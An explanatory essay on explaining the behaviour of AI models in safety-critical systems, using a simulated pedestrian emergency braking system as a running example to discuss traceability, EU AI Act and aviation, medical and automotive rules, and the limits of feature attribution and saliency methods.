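# Explaining the Behaviour of AI in Safety-Critical Systems

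## What does it mean to explain a safety-critical AI system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, pacemakers, railway signals and car brakes. Engineers now build some of these systems around a model, a component that turns inputs into outputs using numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. A model might pick out pedestrians in camera images or estimate whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The system also includes the sensors, ordinary software, procedures and people that the model works with.

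Explaining a safety-critical AI system means answering a "why" question about its behaviour for a particular person with a particular purpose. Engineers have answered such questions about conventional software for decades, and their method shows what is lost when a system includes an AI model.

### From requirement to code and back

The main standard for airborne software in civil aviation is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how developers following it link four levels of records when a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements, and source code. The links connect each system requirement to the software requirements that refine it, the code that implements it, and the tests that check it. They also connect each piece of code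 back to a requirement, and code without one counts against the applicant in certification even if it works perfectly.

Engineers call a system traceable when they can follow its behaviour back to the code that produced it and the requirements behind that code. For example, a car might brake automatically when a collision is less than four seconds away. If it brakes too late, an engineer can find the line of code that checks the time to collision, then the requirement that sets the four-second threshold, then the record of who chose it and why. Traceability does not guarantee that four seconds was a good choice, but it does mean that a person wrote the faulty line or requirement and that the engineer can find it.

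The four-second rule comes from SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). Borg and colleagues built SMIRK in a driving simulator. They took the four-second figure from an earlier research system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. SMIRK has never driven a real car, but its published code and data make it a good running example.

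The system's radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code computes the time to collision. If that is below four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.448 counts as a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power. Most of this process can be traced in the conventional way, but not the pedestrian detector.

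### Where the chain breaks

No programmer wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. The developers gave the network images $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a training program searched for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\hat\theta \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output, and the loss function $L$ measures how far that output is from the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question with score $p$, SMIRK's loss is $-[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, which is close to zero when the score is close to the correct answer $y$. People wrote $L$ and the search procedure, so both are traceable. The search procedure, not a person, set the values in $\hat\theta$, which in SMIRK are about 7.5 million numbers that determine what the detector does.

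Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neural networks are hard to certify. The intended behaviour emerges from training instead of being written as "shall" statements, and no human can read the weights, so it is hard to trace requirements directly to the implementation. Test coverage, a standard check on testing, also becomes less useful. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide a fault. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

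Researchers disagree about why the chain breaks. Zietsman attributes much of the problem to non-determinism, meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. That explanation fits language models that sample their words, but it fits a detector with frozen parameters poorly, since the same image will ordinarily get the same score every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues seem closer to being right, because a detector can be repeatable and still contain no statement of what it is doing. They describe such outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable" and attribute the problem to logic that comes from learnt correlations.

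Part of the old chain survives. Borg and colleagues drew up a matrix that links requirements on the learned component to requirements on the data, wherever the data bear on them. For example, it links the requirement that the component miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres to the requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian the car may meet. This resembles DO-178C with data in place of code, except that the link is between two documents and doesn't extend to the parameters. The full collection contains every type of pedestrian available in the simulator, but the part the developers used for training contains three adults.

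### The detector's pipeline

A development pipeline is the chain of steps that produces and runs a model. SMIRK's begins with a workshop in which the team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. The team then set numerical limits for each. They took the target of 93% accuracy within 80 metres from a worked example in published safety guidance and tested whether it suited SMIRK. They also limited use to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, upright.

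The team next collected data using a simulator. They scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in all, varying speed, angle and distance. The figures came from the simulator's catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. Nobody on the team decided to leave out girls, but they did so by accepting the catalogue as it was.

Labelling, the step that supplies the correct answers, was automatic too. The simulator marked the pedestrian's pixels and a script turned them into boxes. In one image that Borg and colleagues reproduce, the "true" box was much too large, probably because of a single stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm. The detector had drawn a smaller box, so the evaluation counted its output as an error, although the label was the questionable part.

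The developers trained an unmodified version of YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf network design. They kept its default loss function and search procedure settings, and ran through the training images ten times. These images showed a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in business dress. The developers kept the other five figures, including the only child, for testing. The simulated world was so uniform that using the same figures in training and testing would have made the tests too easy to be trustworthy.

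The developers then tuned the cut-off score above which the detector reports a pedestrian. They chose 0.448, using 27,843 images set aside for tuning, to keep false detections within their limit. A lower cut-off would detect more pedestrians but also cause more braking for pedestrians who aren't there.

SMIRK's pipeline more or less ends in simulation. A manufacturer would then convert the network to run on a small computer in the car, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the training and operating environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. Once the car is in use, drivers, dirty lenses, unfamiliar streets and software updates can each alter what the system does.

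### Causes and justifications

Suppose a company ported SMIRK to a real car, and the car failed to brake for a child running across a country road. The detector had given the child a score of 0.41. Why did the car not brake?

One kind of answer gives the causes of the output. For example, the score fell below 0.448, perhaps because the parameters came from training on three adults and so the child's outline added little to it. Such claims are true or false, and an explanation is faithful when it reports what actually produced the output rather than a plausible story. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, though. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one could print every weight and activation in a network. The printout would be accurate, but for any realistic problem no one could understand it. Accordingly, the European Union Aviation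 Safety Agency (EASA) took the audience into account in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which defines explainability as providing "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results.

People also want to know why it was acceptable to build the system this way, which that definition leaves out. An answer to that question is a justification. SMIRK's developers could defend the cut-off by saying that it keeps false detections to 0.1% per image, which matters because, according to their hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but has no chance to counteract sudden ghost braking. This is an argument about what people ought to have done, so it can't be established by measuring the network.

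Even a complete causal account of the missed child would not settle whether accepting a 7% miss rate was justified. The car plainly failed SMIRK's top requirement, which is to brake whenever a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. But the numerical limits on misses are all statistical, so a particular miss may not breach any of them. Up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres may go undetected, and in 99% of five-image sequences the detector may miss the pedestrian in one image of the five. In conventional software an investigator looks for the point where the code departs from its specification, but here there may be no such point.

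Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as the score of 0.41. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as whether and why it gives children lower scores than adults. An engineer repairing the system needs more than a local explanation. Sheh and Monteath separately distinguish explaining how a model used its inputs from explaining how training data and background knowledge produced the model. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the output helps a little, but the people in charge would also want to know how the model came to rely on those pixels, since that may suggest where else it will make the same mistake.

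### Back to the people who built it

Most technical work on the subject is called explainable AI, or XAI, and its methods describe the model or its outputs. A common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that such methods cannot provide a justification, however good they become.

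Their reasoning starts with an attribution result showing that a certain feature carries a large weight in the model. The feature has that weight because relying on it gave accurate results during training. But people chose the training data, defined what counted as accurate, and decided how to trade one type of error against another. Explaining the weight therefore means looking beyond the model to the decisions people made during development. In their view, people are answerable for those decisions, and XAI methods belong within a wider framework of accountability.

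McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Two neural networks predicted whether a patient would be ready to come off mechanical ventilation within the next hour. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, a gap of one or two cases in a test set of 231 patient admissions. Feature attribution showed that they relied on different factors. The first relied almost not at all on age, gender or ethnicity and more on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second relied more on age and gender. This difference is useful to a regulator because the accuracy figures don't show it. It does not settle which network to approve, because someone still has to decide what a ventilator model may rely on and defend that decision. McDermid and colleagues also caution that a model that ignores gender may still be biased.

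This argument seems right about justification, but it needs more care as a guide to causes. The cut-off of 0.448 fits the argument well, since identifiable people chose it for a stated reason. The missing girls fit less well, because that gap came with the catalogue the team decided to use. YOLOv5's default settings are similar, because other developers chose them without SMIRK in mind and may not have recorded their reasons. Even when a decision and its reason are both on record, they don't explain why this child got 0.41. The developers who picked three adult figures could not have worked out the resulting 7.5 million parameters in their heads. It may be fairly easy to trace responsibility back to people, but the causes include data and software that no one fully examined.

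Better records can show how a model was produced, but they do not explain why it gave a particular score. SMIRK's scripts can regenerate its data, and the trained model is public, so an outsider can establish which images and settings produced the model. Most manufacturers offer less than this.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA drew a practical conclusion from this about what evidence an authority should ask for. The same point makes it hard to give a single answer to "why did the car not brake?" An analyst who studies the parameters will find how the score arose, but not why the parameters have the values they do. The training images partly explain those values. They don't explain the cut-off, which was set by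 developers who did not choose the simulator's catalogue. Each of these accounts can be true, but explaining why the system missed the child requires all of them.

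## Who asks for explanations, and what do the rules require?

Many people would ask why the car failed to brake for the child: the engineer who has to repair the detector, accident investigators, the authority that approved the car, the insurer, a court and the child's family. No single answer would suit them all. The law entitles them to less explanation than they might expect. For example, the European Union has created a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but it would not help the child's family.

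### Who wants to know, and when

McDermid and colleagues sort the people who ask for explanations into eight classes. Three of these are people who receive a prediction without using the system, such as patients; end users, such as drivers; and experts, such as clinicians, who act on a prediction and may be held responsible for the result. The other five are regulators, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, insurers, and service providers, the companies that submit a system for approval and vouch for it afterwards.

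All of them want clarity about what the model does. Some also want to check that it complies with a rule or decide how much to trust a prediction. Others want to give informed consent, take back control, challenge a decision or improve the system. The four researchers based the scheme on their own experience working with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to check it. It has no class for developers because the paper focuses on people outside the development team. The scheme is useful mainly because it links each request to a time.

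When an authority is deciding whether to approve the car, nobody has been hurt yet, so there is no particular output to explain. The authority needs a global explanation of the detector and an account of the training data, which would reveal the three adult figures. It would learn very little from a picture of the pixels that mattered in one test image.

After the crash, an investigator has months to study one output, the score of 0.41. McDermid and colleagues suggest counterfactual explanations here, which look for a similar input that would have produced a different output. For example, the investigator could ask whether the detector would have found an adult in the same spot, or the same child walking instead of running. If body size seems to be the reason for the miss, the investigator also needs a global explanation, because every other car with that detector may have the same weakness.

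A doctor using one of the ventilator models has to decide now whether to act on a prediction about one patient. The doctor may have information the model lacks, so it helps to see what the prediction is based on. McDermid and colleagues needed a minute or two on a modest computer to produce feature attributions for the two networks. That is fast enough for a prediction about the next hour, but far too slow for a car less than four seconds from a collision.

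McDermid and colleagues list end users as needing a local explanation at the moment of the decision, but later doubt that drivers of autonomous vehicles would find one useful in practice. They seem right about emergency braking, since nobody could read a reason and act on it in time. But when a car asks its driver to take back control, knowing why could help the driver respond. McDermid and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer might justifiably choose a more powerful model that is harder to understand, provided that investigators can still analyse it after an incident.

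Courts and insurers are interested in more than a single crash. A lawyer may want to know what the model did to the client and whether it treats a whole group of people worse. Insurers may require evidence that a company has met the regulator's rules, and they sometimes set stricter standards of their own.

The family's questions may be only partly about the detector. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute that describes six types of explanation:

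- Rationale: the reasons for a decision, in plain language.
- Responsibility: who developed and managed the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data: which data went into the decision and into building the model.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid biased decisions.
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- Impact: how it considered the effects on individuals and society.

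Only the rationale depends heavily on understanding the model, and people and records can supply most of the rest. For the family, a responsibility explanation would identify who chose the 0.448 cut-off and who accepted three adults as the training figures. The guidance is not binding, and the regulator wrote it for decisions that use personal data, such as those on loans and job applications. The family could not use it to demand an answer from the manufacturer, but it is a good checklist of what people may mean when they ask why.

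### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says the Act is needed partly because it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system made a decision. The overview's examples, a hiring decision and an application for public benefits, concern unfair treatment, not accidents. This focus helps to explain why the Act's right to an explanation has so little to do with safety-critical systems.

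The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, as the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which cover products including medical devices, cars and aircraft.

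Article 13 covers what a provider must tell a deployer. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and describe the training data.

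Interpreting an output is easier than explaining it. A doctor can interpret a ventilator prediction by knowing what it refers to, how often such predictions are right and which patients the tests covered. The doctor may still not know why the model made this prediction for this patient. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

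The requirement for separate figures on particular groups may do more for safety. If it had applied to the car, figures for children could have revealed the detector's weakness before the crash, without anyone looking inside the detector.

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

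Article 14 directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. An overseer who knows when the model is unreliable and has a working stop button could do most of what Article 14 describes without learning why the model produced a particular output.

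### The right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 give information to organisations and their staff, while Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, the right arises when a deployer takes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer to explain clearly what role the AI system played and "the main elements of the decision taken".

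The right does not extend to most safety-critical systems, although its wording mentions health and safety. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, point 2 includes safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Someone injured because an AI system mismanaged a gas network would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. AI built into a regulated product is high-risk under Annex I instead, so the right does not cover it unless its use also appears in Annex III.

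The child's family would fail on several grounds. The car is a regulated product. No deployer took a decision based on the detector's output, because the car did not brake. A private driver is not a deployer, since the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

Article 86 does, however, cover systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients, which Annex III also lists. If a hospital sent a patient to the back of the queue on such a system's advice, the patient could ask the hospital why. The hospital could probably comply by saying that the system rated the case as low priority, which symptoms mattered most, and that a nurse accepted the rating. It would not have to show how the model's parameters produced the rating.

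Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to refer mainly to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people access to information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are much better suited to a refused loan than to a car's failure to detect a pedestrian.

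### Cars and aircraft follow separate rules

Even Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act applies directly to medical devices, which are in Section A of Annex I, but cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles are in Section B. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B. Under most of these articles, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for the products concerned.

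Duties like those in Articles 13 and 14 could therefore reach cars and aircraft through their own regulations. How closely those regulations must follow the Act depends on the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery into Section B and required the Commission to write requirements for it that reflect the Act's. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. In both cases, the Act's requirements include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so neither instruction obliges the Commission to carry over the right to an explanation.

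Medical devices remain in Section A, but their position may change too. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit particular duties where the law on a product already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers.

### The dates and the missing standards

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The amending regulation moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

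A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text.

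The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Late technical standards were a major reason for the postponement. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The standards on transparency and human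 oversight matter most here, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed them as under development in July.

These standards could settle much of what Article 13 requires. The article does not define "sufficiently transparent", and a provider could read it as requiring anything from a clear manual to an explanation beside every prediction. The international standards bodies published a technical specification on explainability in 2025, but following it does not bring the same legal benefit.

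### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA goes further than Articles 13 and 14 in asking for explanations. Its 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance that manufacturers can use to prepare an application for approval. It treats explanations for pilots and other end users separately from those for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-04 are in the part for the second group.

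EXP-01 requires the applicant to list everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life. The list must give their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. This is close to what McDermid and colleagues recommend, because the applicant identifies who needs an explanation before choosing a method of explaining.

EXP-02 requires the applicant to describe what each of those people needs. EASA expects the explanations to help at least to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias in the model, and establish the "absence of unintended behaviours". The last goal is very ambitious, because an explanation may reveal a problem, such as a detector relying on shadows, but failing to find one does not show that there is none.

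EXP-03 requires the applicant to identify and document methods that meet these needs. The methods may explain the whole model, individual outputs or both. For image networks, EASA suggests, among other methods, finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network and using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. It calls these suggestions illustrative and expects them to change as research progresses. The objective itself does not set a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

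EXP-04 requires the system to be able to indicate how much confidence to place in an output, based on actual measurements or a calculation of the uncertainty. SMIRK's score of 0.41 might not be enough on its own. The developers might have to show, for instance, how often objects with scores near 0.41 turn out to be pedestrians. Even then, people could use the score to judge how far to trust the output, but not to understand why the detector produced it.

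EASA considers explainability impractical without "learning assurance", the evidence that a trained model performs as intended, and treats it as a prerequisite. It also accepts that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex neural network transparent enough. The explainability objectives are meant to help with this, using methods that EASA describes as a subject of current research.

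EASA developed the approach further in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Duties like those in Articles 13 and 14 of the Act could enter aviation law through these specifications. The proposal starts with the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, and EASA intends the framework to allow for others later.

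The other document is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The 2024 version covered AI that assists people or works alongside them. The new one adds advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

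Advanced automation changes who needs an explanation. If nobody is present to question an output during a flight, nobody will read an explanation on a cockpit screen. Engineers and investigators would need to reconstruct afterwards what happened, so the recording duties elsewhere in EASA's guidance become more important.

### Medicine

American law has a test that sounds much more like a requirement to give reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat patients.

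In guidance issued in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended that such software provide a plain-language description of the algorithm, information about the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant information about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Much of this describes the software in general, but the clinician can check a particular recommendation against the details about the patient. The test itself is in the statute, so it still applied after the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026.

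Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but it may count as a device and need the FDA's authorisation. A neural network can obtain that authorisation through evidence of its performance, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, and radiology accounts for most FDA-authorised AI devices. The test therefore gives some developers an incentive to make their software's recommendations open to review, but it does not require every developer to do so.

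The FDA's 2022 guidance also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a machine's advice without considering other information. Even a faithful explanation may not help a clinician who has no time to read it.

### Cars

International rules for cars rely more on tests. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking in passenger cars, limits the speed at which a car may hit a target in specified tests, including tests with a dummy pedestrian. The manufacturer must also give the authorities documents that describe the system's functions and its response to faults, but these need not explain any particular output. A car could pass the tests and still fail to detect a child on a country road, without anyone knowing why.

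UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a lane while the driver does something else. The car must give the driver notice to take back control and must record these requests. It can meet both requirements without being able to explain what its perception model detected. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems more generally. The draft would require the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case mainly justifies putting the car on the road and need not explain each thing the car does.

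### Which rules require a reason for each output?

None of these rules requires car or aircraft manufacturers to explain every output of their models. The rules that come closest apply to other systems or only under certain conditions.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must receive | Does it require a reason for each output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using the system | Enough information to interpret and use its output | No |
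| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | The means to understand its limits, override it and stop it | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | It requires reasons for the decision, but not a full account of the model's output |
| EASA, EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Engineers, authorities and investigators | Explanations suited to their stated needs | Only if the applicant identifies that need |
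| EASA, EXP-04 | People relying on or examining the output | An indication of confidence | No |
| US test for clinical software | Clinicians | The basis for a recommendation | Yes, but only as a condition of an exemption |
| UN Regulations 152 and 157 | Approval authorities | Test results and a description of the system | No |

People who use or oversee a system often have good reason to value reliability, or knowing where the system fails, over explanations. A driver gains more from a car that brakes reliably than from one that produces explanations of its failures, and a doctor may be better served by knowing which patients a model handles badly than by a heat map of uncertain accuracy.

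The case for requiring reasons is stronger after an accident. An investigator has time to examine a single output, and learning the reason for it could prevent the same failure in thousands of other cars. EASA's objectives would require a manufacturer to plan for such an investigation before the system enters service, while the two UN regulations on cars require no comparable plan for explaining the model. But the plan helps only if some method can recover why the detector gave the child a score of 0.41, and under EXP-03, the applicant must find that method.

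## How much can a look inside the model explain?

An investigator studying the missed child can run the detector again on the same image and record every number it computes to produce the score of 0.41. That record would be faithful, but nobody could understand it, as Sheh and Monteath warn of such printouts. Researchers have developed ways to simplify it. Feature attribution divides the score among the parts of the image, and other methods trace the steps between the image and the score. Models that produce text can also write reasons for their answers, which are the easiest explanations to read.

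### Dividing a score among the parts of the input

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, rests on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the $p$ features of an input, such as a patient's age and breathing rate or the regions of an image, and the winnings are the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from a baseline. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

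$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $j$ is added to the features already in $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is the average change over every possible order of adding the features.

The baseline represents a feature's absence. A network needs a value for every pixel, so an analyst can't delete part of an image and has to replace it, for example with black pixels or pixels from other images.

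Suppose the analyst divides the image into the child and the surroundings, and uses pictures of empty roads as the baseline. In this invented example, the average score is 0.05 when both parts come from the baseline, 0.25 with only the real child, 0.09 with only the real surroundings, and 0.41 with both. The child raises the score by 0.20 if added first and 0.32 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.26. The surroundings raise it by 0.04 if added first and 0.16 if added second, so their value is 0.10. The two values sum to 0.36, the difference between the real image's 0.41 and the baseline's 0.05.

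These numbers explain why the child scored higher than an empty road, but the family wants to know why the score was so low. To explain that, the analyst could change the baseline to a picture of an adult in the same spot. If the adult scored 0.80, the attributions would sum to −0.39 and divide up the shortfall. Both sets of numbers would be correct, but someone who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which difference they explain.

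Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely practical because 30 features form more than a billion sets, so software samples some of the sets at random. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that two runs with different random seeds may identify different features as important for the same model and input.

For images, analysts often use saliency maps, one of the methods EASA suggests. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A method called Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

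$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Like Shapley values, these attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline's.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A saliency map that outlines the child doesn't necessarily explain the detector, because a simple edge-detection program could draw the same outline without using the detector. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers and drew the map again. A map that explains what the network learned should change, because everything the network has learned is in its parameters.

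They illustrated the idea with the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights necessarily changes the explanation. In real networks, they randomised the layers individually and also cumulatively from the output end. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces much sharper maps, failed because its maps barely changed when they randomised the network's upper layers.

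*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) has pictures of such failures. In one, the shape of a bird remains visible in the map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. In another, a handwritten 3 remains visible even though the network learned from randomised data. An investigator who saw only these maps might conclude that the networks recognised the bird and the digit.

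Later work complicated the verdict on particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the test images. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed. The original failures may therefore be due as much to using pictures with one central object as to the method. This matters for SMIRK, whose images contain at most one pedestrian. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to object detectors, the type of network SMIRK uses, so a manufacturer could run them before relying on a map.

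Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. It doesn't show that the map is correct, and there is usually no correct map to compare it with.

### Different methods, different answers

Methods that pass can still contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Many people who use these methods at work told the researchers that they resolved such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

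Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. A gradient measures how the model's output responds to small changes in the image, while a Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline. But disagreement also lets a manufacturer run several methods after a crash and publish the most favourable map. Naming the method and baseline in advance would prevent this, though it wouldn't show that the method was the right one.

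Even a perfect method would have trouble with features that rise and fall together, such as a patient's height and weight. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. It starts from the fact that equally good models may differ in whether they use height or weight more. A faithful ranking has to reflect each model's use of the features, and a complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. A ranking that does both must therefore change from one model to the next, which makes it unstable.

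The two ventilator networks that McDermid and colleagues compared were almost equally accurate, yet one relied more on age and gender. A hospital that retrains its model could see the ranking of features change even if accuracy and the patients stayed the same. The ranking describes one trained network, so an approval based on it should not carry over to the next version without a new analysis.

### Can attributions predict what the model would do?

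An investigator looking for a counterfactual explanation might ask whether the score would have been higher if the child had worn a brighter jacket. Even if an attribution gives brightness a positive value, the investigator cannot safely infer that more brightness would have raised the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such an inference can be no better than guessing.

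Their theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one image or a collection of images. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which many users consider advantages.

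The theorem also needs conditions on the feature and the model:

- The feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value.
- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range the question is about.
- The class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Neural networks of moderate size normally meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and attributions work well for them.

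Now suppose the analyst has to decide between two hypotheses, that the score rises with brightness near the actual value or that it falls, using only the attribution. Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

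$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

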